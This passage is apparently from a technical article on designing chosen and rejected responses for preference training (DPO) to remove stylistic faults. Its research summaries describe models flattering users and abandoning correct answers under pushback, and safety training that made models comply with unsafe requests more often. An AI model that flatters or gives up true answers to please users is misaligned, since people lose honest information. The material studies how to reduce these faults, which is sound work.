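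The pattern matters when a trainer chooses prompts. Questions about baking and chemistry may produce little natural flattery, while prompts in which users share opinions or their own writing should produce plenty. A trainer who tests only on factual questions could conclude that the flattery is gone when the model still flatters users about their views.

The measure can't detect a model that withholds deserved praise. $X$ can't fall below zero, so a model that never praises anyone gets a perfect score. A counter-pair should reward praise that the user has earned. Suppose the user baked four loaves, changed only the proofing time, and asks what to try next. The chosen response might include "Changing only the proofing time was a good way to find the cause", while the rejected response gives the same advice without that sentence. The sentence praises the method and gives a reason. In the psychological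 research that Vennemeyer and colleagues review, praise for a process is associated with greater persistence, and praise for the person with self-worth that depends on success.

#### Rewriting an answer in graded steps

A trainer could ask a model to make an answer slightly more or less sycophantic, but the steps may be very uneven. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, created seven versions of each answer to find features inside a model that rise steadily with sycophancy. They began with prompts in which a user describes themselves and asks for an opinion. A model was told to answer neutrally, and its answer became level 0. It then rewrote the answer three times, making each version more sycophantic than the last, to produce levels +1 to +3. Three rewrites in the opposite direction produced levels −1 to −3.

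Language models rated the results for 25 prompts. In the table, the overall score runs from −10 for extreme rejection to +10 for extreme sycophancy, and the next three columns run from 0 to 4. Belief conformity means going along with what the user believes.

| Level | Overall score | Overt flattery | Belief conformity | Politeness | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −9.22 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 351 |
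| −2 | −8.52 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 396 |
| −1 | −5.78 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 412 |
| 0 | 6.04 | 1.20 | 1.56 | 2.48 | 454 |
| +1 | 9.70 | 4.00 | 1.68 | 1.60 | 431 |
| +2 | 9.88 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 394 |
| +3 | 9.50 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 370 |

One rewrite towards sycophancy raised flattery from 1.20 to its maximum but barely changed belief conformity. The rewriting model had mostly added praise, which is the kind of change an anti-example should have. Further rewrites made the answers shorter, so praise may have replaced some of their content. The answers also became absurdly exaggerated, and one at level +3 opens with "Dearest Supreme Being". That makes a poor rejected response, because a chat model would hardly ever write it unprompted.

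One rewrite in the opposite direction removed nearly all the flattery, but it also cut politeness from 2.48 to 0.48 and turned the answers into rejections. This overcorrection was measured in the data, not in a trained model. A model trained with these answers as chosen responses could learn to be rude.

The supposedly neutral answers were also sycophantic, averaging 6.04 overall. They contain the model's ordinary flattery, which makes them better rejected responses than the extreme versions. An editor can turn one into a chosen response by deleting the praise and keeping the courtesy.

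### Sycophantic agreement

Agreement can't be added so neatly, because the advice has to change with it:

> You're right, it's the flour. Two hours at 18 °C is long enough for sourdough, so a stronger bread flour should give you a lighter loaf.

This reply contains no praise and is wrong. As a rejected response, it teaches the model not to give in to the user, but also that two hours is too short. The pair may be useful, but the reply isn't an anti-example, because it is faulty in its content as well as its style.

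Evidence also suggests that models represent the two behaviours separately. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) used simple sums and facts that the models knew. They computed separate directions in a model's internal space for sycophantic agreement, agreement with a user who is right, and praise. To find each direction, they averaged the model's internal activations over replies that showed the behaviour and subtracted the average over replies that didn't.

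The researchers compared directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Qwen3-30B, the similarity between the directions for the two kinds of agreement was about 0.99 in the early layers and had fallen to about 0.07 by layer 25. The praise direction's similarity to both stayed below 0.2 in all layers. Adding one of the directions to the activations changed the matching behaviour and had little effect on the other two. The same held in two smaller models.

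Preference pairs that train against praise may therefore leave false agreement unchanged, and vice versa. The result also suggests that a model can stop agreeing with false claims without becoming less willing to agree with true ones. But Vennemeyer and colleagues changed activations along a chosen direction. Preference training changes many parameters without such a direction, so it could still affect all three behaviours.

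#### Guarding against needless contradiction

If the user is wrong in every pair and the chosen response always corrects them, "always disagree" fits the data as well as "say what is true". The model can learn the difference only if some users are right. Suppose the user describes the same dense loaf but suspects that two hours was too short. The chosen response agrees:

> Yes, two hours at 18 °C is too short for sourdough. It rises slowly in a cool room, and underproofed dough bakes dense. Next time, you could wait until a dent from your finger springs back slowly. That may take a few more hours, or less time in a warmer spot.

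The rejected response replaces "Yes" with "It isn't quite that simple" and then gives the same advice. The objection is empty because the rest of the response supports the user. Both responses state the same facts, so they differ only in manner, unlike the pair in which a response blames the flour. The risk of needless contradiction is an inference, and a trainer can test for it by measuring, before and after training, how often the model agrees with users who are right.

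### Padding

This version adds an empty introduction, a restatement and an empty conclusion, and a reader could delete all three and lose nothing:

> *When a loaf of sourdough comes out dense, there can be a number of possible reasons, and it is worth taking a moment to think them through.* The flour is probably fine. Two hours at 18 °C is too short for sourdough, which rises slowly in a cool room, and underproofed dough bakes dense. *In other words, the dough has not had enough time to rise, and dough that has not risen enough gives a dense loaf.* Next time, you could wait until a dent from your finger springs back slowly. That may take a few more hours, or less time in a warmer spot. *Overall, giving the dough the time it needs is the key thing to keep in mind.*

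Reward models may encourage padding because they often give higher scores for extra text. In their study of "rather than", Zamaraeva and colleagues scored 424 sentences from research papers with the "rather than" clause, without it, and with an ordinary clause of the same length in its place. All four reward models scored the original higher than the shortened sentence. Adding the ordinary clause instead produced between 54% and 70% of that gain. Some of the ordinary clauses may have added information, so the result shows a preference for extra text in general, not specifically for padding.

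Preference training can pass this taste on to a chat model. After Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on counselling preferences, it wrote longer replies than GPT-4o. Therapists compared the two models' replies to 100 clients and preferred the trained model on six of the seven principles, but on clarity it won only 20% of the comparisons. In another 100 comparisons, with replies of similar length, it won 66% on clarity, so the extra length seems to have made its replies harder to follow. The longer replies probably contained useful material as well as padding, since they did well on the other principles.

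Of these faults, only padding necessarily makes the answer much longer. The three added sentences take the reply from 55 words to 121, or 2.2 times the length of the chosen response. Putting one in each of three pairs would keep each rejected response within 1.5 times the length of the chosen one. The shorter answer would still be the chosen one in every pair, so the model could lower its loss simply by writing less.

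#### Guarding against missing detail

Evidence for overcorrection is stronger here than for the other faults. The bold-headings model went further than its examples, and length is just as easy to reduce. That a model would cut useful advice along with the filler is still an inference. To guard against it, a counter-pair can keep the original prompt and the plain reply, and reject a version that leaves too much out:

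> The flour is probably fine. Let the dough rise for longer next time.

This response is accurate but doesn't explain why two hours was too short or how to tell when the dough is ready. Like the reply that blames the flour, it differs from the chosen response in content, so the model learns completeness as well as style from the pair. This is unavoidable when the fault is missing detail.

Word counts give a rough idea of how many such pairs to include. The short reply is 42 words shorter than the plain one, and a reply with only one of the three padding sentences is 22 words longer on average. One short reply for every two padded ones would make the chosen and rejected responses almost equal in average length. The shorter answer would still be the chosen one in two pairs out of three, so the trainer should also include prompts that need a long answer, such as a request for a full baking schedule,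 with a complete reply as the chosen response.

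## How close should the rejected answer be to the chosen one?

A rejected response that closely resembles the chosen one isolates the fault, as Winston's near misses did. But training on such a pair is meant to make one text more likely and a very similar text less likely. If the two are too similar, the update can be weak, or the model can become less likely to write either. Closeness can mean that two answers are equally convincing, share most of their words, or produce similar activity inside the network, and a pair can be close in one of these ways but not the others.

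### Wrong solutions that look right

The best case for closeness comes from mathematics. The researchers behind *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* wanted rejected solutions that are wrong but convincing. They first trained a reward model to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Then they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to write bad solutions that look good, with this reward:

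- A well-formatted solution with a wrong answer earned one point, plus a bonus for a high score from the reward model and another for the quality of its reasoning.
- A well-formatted solution with the right answer earned only the bonus for reasoning.
- A badly formatted solution lost a point, so the model couldn't succeed by leaving out the answer.

The researchers used these solutions as the rejected responses in DPO. The chosen responses were correct solutions by the model in training, which had already been through reinforcement learning on mathematics. The table gives average scores on seven tests, five of them in mathematics. (The averages in the paper are lower because they divide the same seven scores by eight.)

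| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| Then DPO with ordinary wrong solutions | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| Then DPO with plausible wrong solutions | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Plausible wrong solutions added 0.3 to 0.6 points, much less than the 2.03% improvement claimed in the paper's abstract. The 7B model improved on four tests but got worse on three.

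The contrast with ordinary wrong solutions is more striking, especially for the 3B model, which lost 4.4 points when trained on the ordinary ones. But plausibility may not explain all of this, because the two sets probably differ in other ways too. The plausible solutions came from a model trained to write them, while the ordinary ones came from sampling answers and keeping the failures.

The researchers also tried dropping the requirement that the rejected solutions be wrong. When they trained the original 7B model on the resulting data, its average on the mathematics tests fell from 33.3 to 27.0, whereas the full method raised it to 34.5. A rejected response can resemble the chosen one in almost every way, but it must still have the fault. The equivalent mistake in a style dataset would be leaving the boilerplate out of a rejected sourdough reply.

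These results are about reasoning, as is Hamdan and Yuret's finding that near misses teach more than unrelated wrong answers. A plausible wrong solution is written in an acceptable style but has faulty content, whereas an anti-example has good content in the wrong style. The results suggest that rejected answers should be competent, but they don't show how many words those answers should share with the chosen ones.

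### Pairs that differ by a few tokens

Training can go wrong when the chosen and rejected answers share nearly all their words. In *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists*, Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the mistakes models make when calling external software tools. They listed common errors, such as leaving out a required parameter, and had a model add them to correct tool calls, the same method as adding boilerplate to a plain reply. The resulting pairs differed by only a few tokens. When they trained on these pairs with DPO, the gradient shrank towards zero and the log-probabilities of both the correct and the incorrect calls fell.

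The shrinking gradient has two possible explanations. Two nearly identical answers differ in few places, so training on them should produce a small gradient. But DPO also gives a pair less weight as the model learns to separate the two answers, so the gradient would also shrink if training had succeeded. Cui and colleagues didn't include a DPO-trained model among their baselines, so we can't tell from their scores which explanation is right.

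The fall in the correct calls is more worrying, and the gradient formula suggests how it can happen. Suppose the two answers differ in one token and then continue with the same text. If the next shared token has a probability of 0.9 in the correct version, DPO pushes its logit up by $1-0.9=0.1$. If the error lowers that probability to 0.7 in the rejected version, DPO pushes the logit down by $1-0.7=0.3$ there. To the extent that the network treats the two contexts alike, the net push is −0.2, and a correct token becomes less likely.

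This matters less for boilerplate than for tool errors. A closing offer of help has no shared text after it, so the problem can't arise. After an opening such as "Great question!", the advice may be as predictable as it is without the opening, or more so if the model usually starts that way. The net push on the advice would then be zero or upwards.

Cui and colleagues switched to Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which compares each answer with a common reference point instead of with the other answer in the pair. If the chosen response becomes less likely, its own part of the loss then rises, however far the probability of the rejected response falls. They report that the trained models made better tool calls than the original models. In arguing that KTO protects the chosen response, they assume that training pushes harder on that response than on the rejected one. If the trainer gives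 both the same weight, the pushes are equal at the first step and KTO moves the model in the same direction as DPO, so any protection has to develop later in training.

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) reported in *Smaug* that DPO can lower the probability of the chosen response, especially when it differs from the rejected one by only a few insertions, deletions or substitutions (a low edit distance).

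### Likelihood displacement

Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the preference loss improves:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}}\ln\pi_{\text{after}}(y_w\mid x)\;<\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}}\ln\pi_{\text{before}}(y_w\mid x)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs. A fall in the chosen response's probability is benign if the probability goes to responses that are as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. For example, the fall is benign if the plain sourdough reply loses probability to other plain replies with the same advice.

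#### "No", "Never" and "Yes"

To find out where the probability goes, Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to one prompt and two single-token answers. Each prompt gave the model a statement to agree or disagree with. After SFT on the chosen tokens, they trained three small models with DPO on one prompt at a time. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

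| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" in other spellings |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |

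The largest fall in probability was harmless, because the model only changed how it spelled "yes". When the chosen and rejected answers had similar meanings, some of the probability went to answers with the opposite meaning.

The toy model with three openings can't reproduce this because each opening has a separate logit. A real network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list, the unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two lists. For a single-token pair, DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This raises the logit of every token whose unembedding points that way.

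Suppose each unembedding has two numbers, one for how negative the word is and one for how ordinary it is as a short answer. Let "No" be (1, 1), "Never" (2, 0) and "Yes" (−1, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding by (1, 1) − (2, 0) = (−1, 1), toward less negative and more ordinary words. The logit of "No" changes by 0, that of "Never" by −2 and that of "Yes" by +2. If the three probabilities start at 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, they end at about 0.69, 0.01 and 0.30. The model has learned to avoid "Never", as intended, but most of the probability "Yes" gained came from "No".

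#### Measuring similarity inside the model

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l)=\Big\langle \sum_{k}h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}},\;\sum_{k'}h_{x,\,y_{l,<k'}}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_{k}h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}\Big\|^2$$

The symbol $h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}$ is the hidden embedding after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of the chosen response. The formula sums the embeddings for each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen response's sum. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability.

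They tested the score on UltraFeedback by training on groups of 512 pairs with low, medium or high scores. Groups with higher scores always had a larger fall in the likelihood of the chosen responses, and in the lowest-scoring groups that likelihood rose. Edit distance did not predict displacement.

This seems to conflict with Pal and colleagues' finding, but the most similar pairs in UltraFeedback may be unusual. Yang and colleagues, who developed DPO-Shift, found a pair in the dataset whose chosen and rejected responses are both "Female." DPO learns nothing from such a pair because the chosen and rejected terms cancel. Identical responses also have a CHES score of zero, while other pairs can score far above zero, so sharing more words doesn't necessarily mean a higher score.

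Response length strongly affects the score. Razin and colleagues noticed that in high-scoring pairs the rejected response was often longer. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive, so every extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. As a crude illustration, suppose every embedding were the same unit vector. The score would then be $n_w(n_l-n_w)$, where $n_w$ and $n_l$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. If we count words instead of tokens, pairing the plain 55-word sourdough reply with its boilerplate version gives a score of 55 × 10 = 550. Pairing it with the padded version gives 55 × 66 = 3,630, and pairing it with the 13-word version that leaves out the reasons gives 55 × −42 = −2,310.

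Real embeddings vary, so these numbers show only the direction of the effect. Padding pairs seem most likely to cause displacement. The short rejected replies that teach the model not to leave out detail may also reduce that risk.

Counter-pairs may also increase displacement. Razin and colleagues' theory predicts more of it when a chosen response also appears as the rejected response to another prompt, as the plain sourdough reply does in the funeral pair. The pair is needed to teach the model when sympathy is appropriate, but the trainer could reduce the conflict by wording the advice differently.

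#### When training to refuse made models comply

The same problem can affect a model's safety. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two answers to every prompt in a set of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and the refusal became the chosen answer. If both answers were of the same kind, a reward model chose between them. DPO on these pairs made the models refuse less often, when it should have made them refuse more. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

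In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, much like preferring "No" over "Never". Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered that of the other, and harmful answers became more likely. Training only on pairs of refusals reduced the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of non-refusals.

Anti-example pairs that target boilerplate share most of their text and all differ in the same respect, whereas the two refusals were separate drafts, and the reward model could prefer one for any number of reasons. But one type of style pair does resemble the refusals. To teach a model to prefer specific sympathy to stock sympathy, a trainer might reject "Your feelings are completely valid" in favour of "I'm so sorry about your mother". Both replies are warm, and if the difference between them points away from warmth, as the difference between "No" and "Never" pointed away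 from negation, the model could become colder. Nobody has tested this, but adding pairs in which a reply without sympathy is rejected would guard against it.

### Rejected answers that are too unlikely

Making the two answers very different can also go wrong, especially if the model would hardly ever write the rejected one. The danger is the squeezing effect, which makes the model's favourite text even more likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out how it redistributes probability. Take a reversed SFT step of size $\eta$ on one rejected token. For every other token $v$, the formulas for the logits give

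$$\frac{p_v^{\text{new}}}{p_v}=\frac{e^{\eta p_v}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the same for all tokens. The likelier a token already is, the larger the factor. Ren and Sutherland prove that the rejected token always loses and that the most likely of the other tokens always gains. The rest may gain or lose. They lose most when the rejected token was already rare and one alternative dominates.

Suppose training has almost eliminated "Great question!" but the model has switched to "Certainly!". One more reversed step of size 1 on "Great question!" has this effect:

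| Opening | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Certainly!" | 60% | 69% |
| "The flour is probably fine" | 25% | 20% |
| Another plain opening | 14% | 10% |
| "Great question!" | 1% | 0.2% |

Training against one stock phrase has made another more common and both plain openings rarer.

A chosen response can prevent this at the point where the two answers first differ. If training on the pair also raises the logit of "The flour is probably fine" by 1 while lowering that of "Great question!" by 1, "Certainly!" falls to 42% and the chosen opening rises to 48%. This protection is weaker further into the rejected response, where training only pushes the rejected text down. That is one reason to keep the faulty passage short and return to the shared text soon after it.

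Ren and Sutherland checked their account on small Pythia and Qwen models. At every position in the chosen answers, they recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token, whether or not that token was the one in the answer. Over eight passes of DPO through the data, the sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63, faster than SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen answers themselves (from −130 to −90).

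Another measurement from the same paper is more encouraging for teaching style. Rephrasings of the rejected answers lost probability faster than rephrasings of the chosen ones, although the model had never trained on either set of rephrasings. If this holds for boilerplate, training against one greeting should also reduce close variants that the trainer didn't include.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* links the squeezing effect to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already easily distinguishes from good ones. A cartoonish anti-example, such as one that greets the user as a supreme being, is an easy negative.

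### When one stock phrase replaces another

In style training, displacement most likely replaces one verbal tic with another, but there is little direct evidence of this. The studies of displacement and squeezing used refusals, single words and general preference data, and none counted stock phrases before and after training.

Ren and Sutherland found a hint that style affects how a model generalises. When they trained a model on one ChatGPT answer, other ChatGPT answers also became more likely, regardless of their meaning. They suggest that ChatGPT's favourite idioms may act as a fingerprint. If one large model writes both the chosen and the rejected replies, the student model may therefore treat them as more similar than their content suggests. The trainer would then have more reason to watch for a fall in the probability of both.

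Final Token Preference Optimization, which *Antislop* (2025) introduces for removing overused phrases, comes closest to being designed for this problem. It takes a text that the model has begun, stops where a banned phrase would start, and trains on only the next token. The rejected response is the first token of the banned phrase. The pair is about as close as it can be, since the chosen and rejected texts differ only in their last token.

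The design avoids two of the problems above. No shared text follows the difference, so none can lose probability by accident, and there is no long rejected passage where training only lowers probabilities. The design also targets the model's most common patterns, so the rejected token starts with plenty of probability to lose. But it can only handle faults that begin at an identifiable token, such as a banned greeting, and not padding spread over several paragraphs.

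Whatever the method, a trainer should also count stock phrases that never appeared in the anti-examples.

### Penalised text that returns

Anti-examples also put unwanted text in front of the model, which raises the possibility that the model will learn to write it. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, built an artificial task to find out whether this can happen. The model had to produce passwords of 16 tokens, each drawn from a set of 26. Training had three phases:

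1. SFT taught the model to write random passwords after the word "regular".
2. DPO trained it to prefer random passwords to 2,560 particular ones, again after "regular". Each of the penalised passwords appeared 60 times.
3. SFT taught it to write 95% of the penalised passwords after the word "reverse", while the training from the earlier phases continued.

The model never got a reward for writing the other 5% of the passwords, which it had seen only as rejected responses. If it wrote them after "reverse" more often than chance, it must have learned them from the penalties and generalised from the rest.

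The held-out passwords became only slightly more likely than chance. A model guessing at random would give each correct token a probability of 1 in 26, or 3.8%. Pythia-160M, a very small model, gave them an average probability of about 4.3% per token, which is 13% higher. Roger measured this at the most favourable moment of the third phase and saw it consistently across eight runs. Even then, the chance of producing a complete password was negligible.

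To get the effect, Roger also had to use the two prefixes and freeze half of the network during the second phase. The effect appeared in only some of the Pythia models, and only when the held-out passwords made up less than a quarter of the total. The third phase explicitly rewarded the model for repeating most of what it had learned to avoid, which no trainer removing boilerplate would do.

The danger seems small for ordinary style faults. A chat model can already write "Great question!", so an anti-example containing that phrase doesn't teach it a new fault. Roger makes a similar distinction about jailbreaks, which usually recover behaviour that the model could produce before anyone trained against it. The experiment is more relevant to text that is new to the model. An anti-example that contains private information, or a form of flattery the model would never have produced on its own,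 teaches it something that later training could bring out.

### Four remedies

Researchers have proposed several ways to stop the chosen response from losing probability. Three of them change the loss, and one changes the data.

**An imitation term.** The simplest remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

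The added term penalizes the model whenever the chosen response becomes less likely, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the term's strength. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, adding this term prevented the fall in refusals. When used to teach a style, however, the term also teaches any fault that the trainer left in both responses, as SFT does.

**DPO-Positive.** Pal and colleagues' loss adds a penalty only when the chosen response is less likely than it was under the reference model. Writing $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gains of the chosen and rejected responses, it replaces DPO's margin $g_w-g_l$ with

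$$g_w-g_l-\lambda\max(0,\,-g_w)$$

The penalty drops to zero once the chosen response is at least as probable as it was under the reference model. *Smaug* reports that DPO-Positive did better than DPO on a wide range of datasets, including ones where the chosen and rejected answers differed a lot.

In DPO-Shift, Yang and colleagues instead multiply the rejected response's gain by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1, which changes the margin to $g_w-f\,g_l$. They prove that one training step then changes the chosen response's log-probability by $(1-f)\,u_1$ more than a DPO step would. Here $u_1$ measures how much the gradients of the two answers point in the same direction, and it was positive on average on UltraFeedback. Lowering $f$ also makes the model separate the two answers less well, so they recommend a factor close to 1. They report better results than DPO on MT-Bench.

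The factor also stops shared text from cancelling completely, so it acts like a weak imitation term for that text. If both answers in a pair were "Female.", DPO would leave that answer's probability unchanged, while DPO-Shift would raise it slightly.

The table compares these margins for two outcomes that DPO treats as equally good. A larger margin means a lower loss.

| Loss | Chosen +5, rejected −15 | Chosen −5, rejected −25 |
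|---|---|---|
| DPO | 20 | 20 |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.95$ | 19.25 | 18.75 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda=5$ | 20 | −5 |

DPO-Shift slightly favours the outcome in which the chosen response became more likely. DPO-Positive treats the other outcome as a failure.

**Filtering by similarity.** Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. This raised refusal rates more than the imitation term did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Discarding at least 85% of the data wastes a lot of work if someone wrote each pair by hand. Filtering could also remove pairs that are close on purpose, so a trainer should check what the filter discards. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* applies the idea to individual tokens in reinforcement learning, using a score to identify harmful ones before each update.

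Ren and Sutherland suggest a less obvious remedy for squeezing, which is to do SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO. This makes the rejected responses likely enough that DPO can safely lower their probability. They used ChatGPT and Claude 3 to compare the resulting model with one given the usual SFT.

| Passes of DPO | Win rate, judged by ChatGPT (%) | Win rate, judged by Claude 3 (%) |
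|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| 2 | 65.2 | 51.5 |
| 4 | 69.3 | 60.5 |
| 6 | 66.7 | 54.3 |

The new model was slightly worse before DPO, as expected after training on rejected answers, but better after it. The judges rated general quality. For a style fault, the method has the drawback of first teaching the model to write boilerplate. This step is unnecessary if the fault is already common, and if it is rare, the trainer has to be confident that DPO will remove what SFT added.

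### A good distance for style pairs

No published experiment seems to have varied the distance between the answers in a style pair and then counted how often the fault appeared in the model's output. The evidence still supports keeping the content of the two answers the same. In the character dialogue study, for example, giving both answers the same reasoning slightly improved the style score. There is little reason to make the rejected answer worse in other ways, since results in the delta learning experiments stopped improving once the quality gap reached a moderate size.

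Because of the squeezing effect, how close the rejected reply is to what the model would write may matter even more than how close it is to the chosen reply.

The original sourdough pair, with nearly identical advice and ten words of common boilerplate, therefore looks like a sensible starting point. The tool-use results are a reason for caution about making the two answers more similar, but those errors changed the content of the calls, and it isn't clear that a stock greeting would do the same damage.

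A trainer could find which distance works best for a particular model with a small test, using three versions of the same few hundred pairs. In the first, the rejected reply would be the chosen reply with the fault added. In the second, it would give the same advice in different words, again with the fault. In the third, it would be a separate draft by the model that happened to contain the fault. The trainer would then train a copy of the model on each version and compare how often each copy writes the targeted phrase, other stock phrases and wrong advice. It would also help to record the log-probability of the chosen replies, but a fall isn't enough reason to stop if the model's own answers are still plain and correct.

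## What else does the model learn from the pairs?

Preference training responds to every consistent difference between the chosen and rejected responses, and the loss does not distinguish the intended difference from the others. If the plain sourdough replies are also shorter than the boilerplate ones, or come from a different model, the trained model can learn those differences too. In the best-documented case, nobody could have found what the model learned unintentionally by reading the pairs.

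### Sycophancy from neutral data

The developers of OLMo 3, a family of open models, published their preference data and a version of the model from each stage of training. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) used these in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* to find where the 7-billion-parameter model picked up sycophantic agreement, which here means giving up correct answers. They did not study style in general.

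Researchers asked each model multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and then challenged its answers. They used 1,000 questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first, and 11 challenges ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." The sycophantic agreement rate, the share of these exchanges in which the model switched to a wrong answer, was 12% after SFT, 32% after DPO and 33% after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

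The DPO stage used about 260,000 pairs. For 125,000 of them, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones, a method based on the delta learning hypothesis. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse responses from a pool of 23 models. The rest were longer conversations.

Hardly any of the pairs contained pushback. A search found 11 in which the user corrected a fact, and no response in those pairs abandoned a correct answer. A judge model also scored how far each response endorsed the user's views, and the average scores for chosen and rejected responses were almost equal. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time, so taken at face value, the data trained the model to correct its users.

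On the pushback test, however, Qwen3-32B switched to a wrong answer 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%. Training on their 125,000 pairs alone brought the OLMo model to 35% according to the paper's main text, or 38.1% according to its detailed results. Both figures are far above the rates of the two models that wrote the data. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that Qwen3-0.6B's responses became the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. But the swap damaged the model in other ways. Its MMLU score dropped from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because it had started to write long answers that the test cut off.

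### The writer of the rejected responses

To see whether the writers' sycophancy explained the result, Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models on the same prompts, each with responses from a different pair of writers. They used nine writers from three model families and always took both from the same family. As a predictor they used

$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

where $s_C$ is the sycophantic agreement rate of the model that wrote the chosen responses and $s_R$ is the rate of the model that wrote the rejected ones. This follows from the way DPO works, since its optimum depends on how much more often a text appears among chosen responses than among rejected ones. The predictor accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates ($R^2 = 0.76$).

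The table gives some of the individual results, all as percentages. The model's own rate before DPO was 12.5%.

| Chosen responses by | Rejected responses by | Rate of chosen writer | Rate of rejected writer | Rate of trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6 | 0.6 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-4B | 13.6 | 6.7 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | 13.6 | 5.3 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 5.3 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
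| OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-32B | 46.4 | 27.1 | 17.9 |
| OLMo-2-32B | OLMo-2-7B | 27.1 | 46.4 | 11.9 |

Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses in the top three rows, yet the trained model's sycophancy rate ranges from 15.8% to 38.1% depending on which model wrote the rejected ones. So much of what the model learns about sycophancy comes from the rejected responses. Checking only the chosen responses for sycophancy would also have given the wrong ranking, because OLMo-2-7B is the most sycophantic writer in the table, but the model that learned from it is among the least sycophantic.

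The ratio doesn't explain everything. Qwen3-14B was slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, but preferring its responses still doubled the trained model's rate of sycophancy. In all the Qwen pairings, the rate rose when the larger model wrote the chosen responses and fell when the smaller one did, so some other difference between large and small models may contribute. In the OLMo-2 pairs, however, the smaller model was more sycophantic, and the trained model's rate rose only when the smaller model wrote the chosen responses, which is evidence against size as the whole explanation.

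SFT on the chosen responses from the full dataset raised the rate to 21.3%, an increase less than half the size of DPO's. Six other methods that learn from both chosen and rejected responses, including KTO and ORPO, matched or exceeded DPO's level, with rates between 32% and 45%. The highest figure is doubtful because about half of that model's second answers were unreadable. Learning from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses therefore raised the rate more than learning from the chosen responses alone, and this effect isn't specific to DPO's formula.

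Blank and colleagues found the same pattern with Tülu 3. It gave in 11.4% of the time after SFT and 7.0% after its developers' own DPO stage, but 27.0% when the researchers replaced the DPO responses with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. All the trained models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the test covers only one kind of conversation. When the challenge named a particular wrong answer, the OLMo model already gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO, so DPO could barely raise the rate.

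Who writes each response matters, as well as how it is worded. If a large model writes the plain sourdough replies and a small one writes the chatty ones, the pairs also reflect the other differences between the two models.

### Why filtering failed

Blank and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy by deleting the training pairs responsible for it, but removing the 60,000 pairs their method ranked highest had little effect. The method averages the model's internal activations on the pushback questions before and after DPO, then subtracts the first average from the second to get a direction of change. It ranks each pair by how closely the difference between its two responses matches that direction. The same method had worked on another unwanted behaviour, where removing 30,000 pairs eliminated 63% of the problem.

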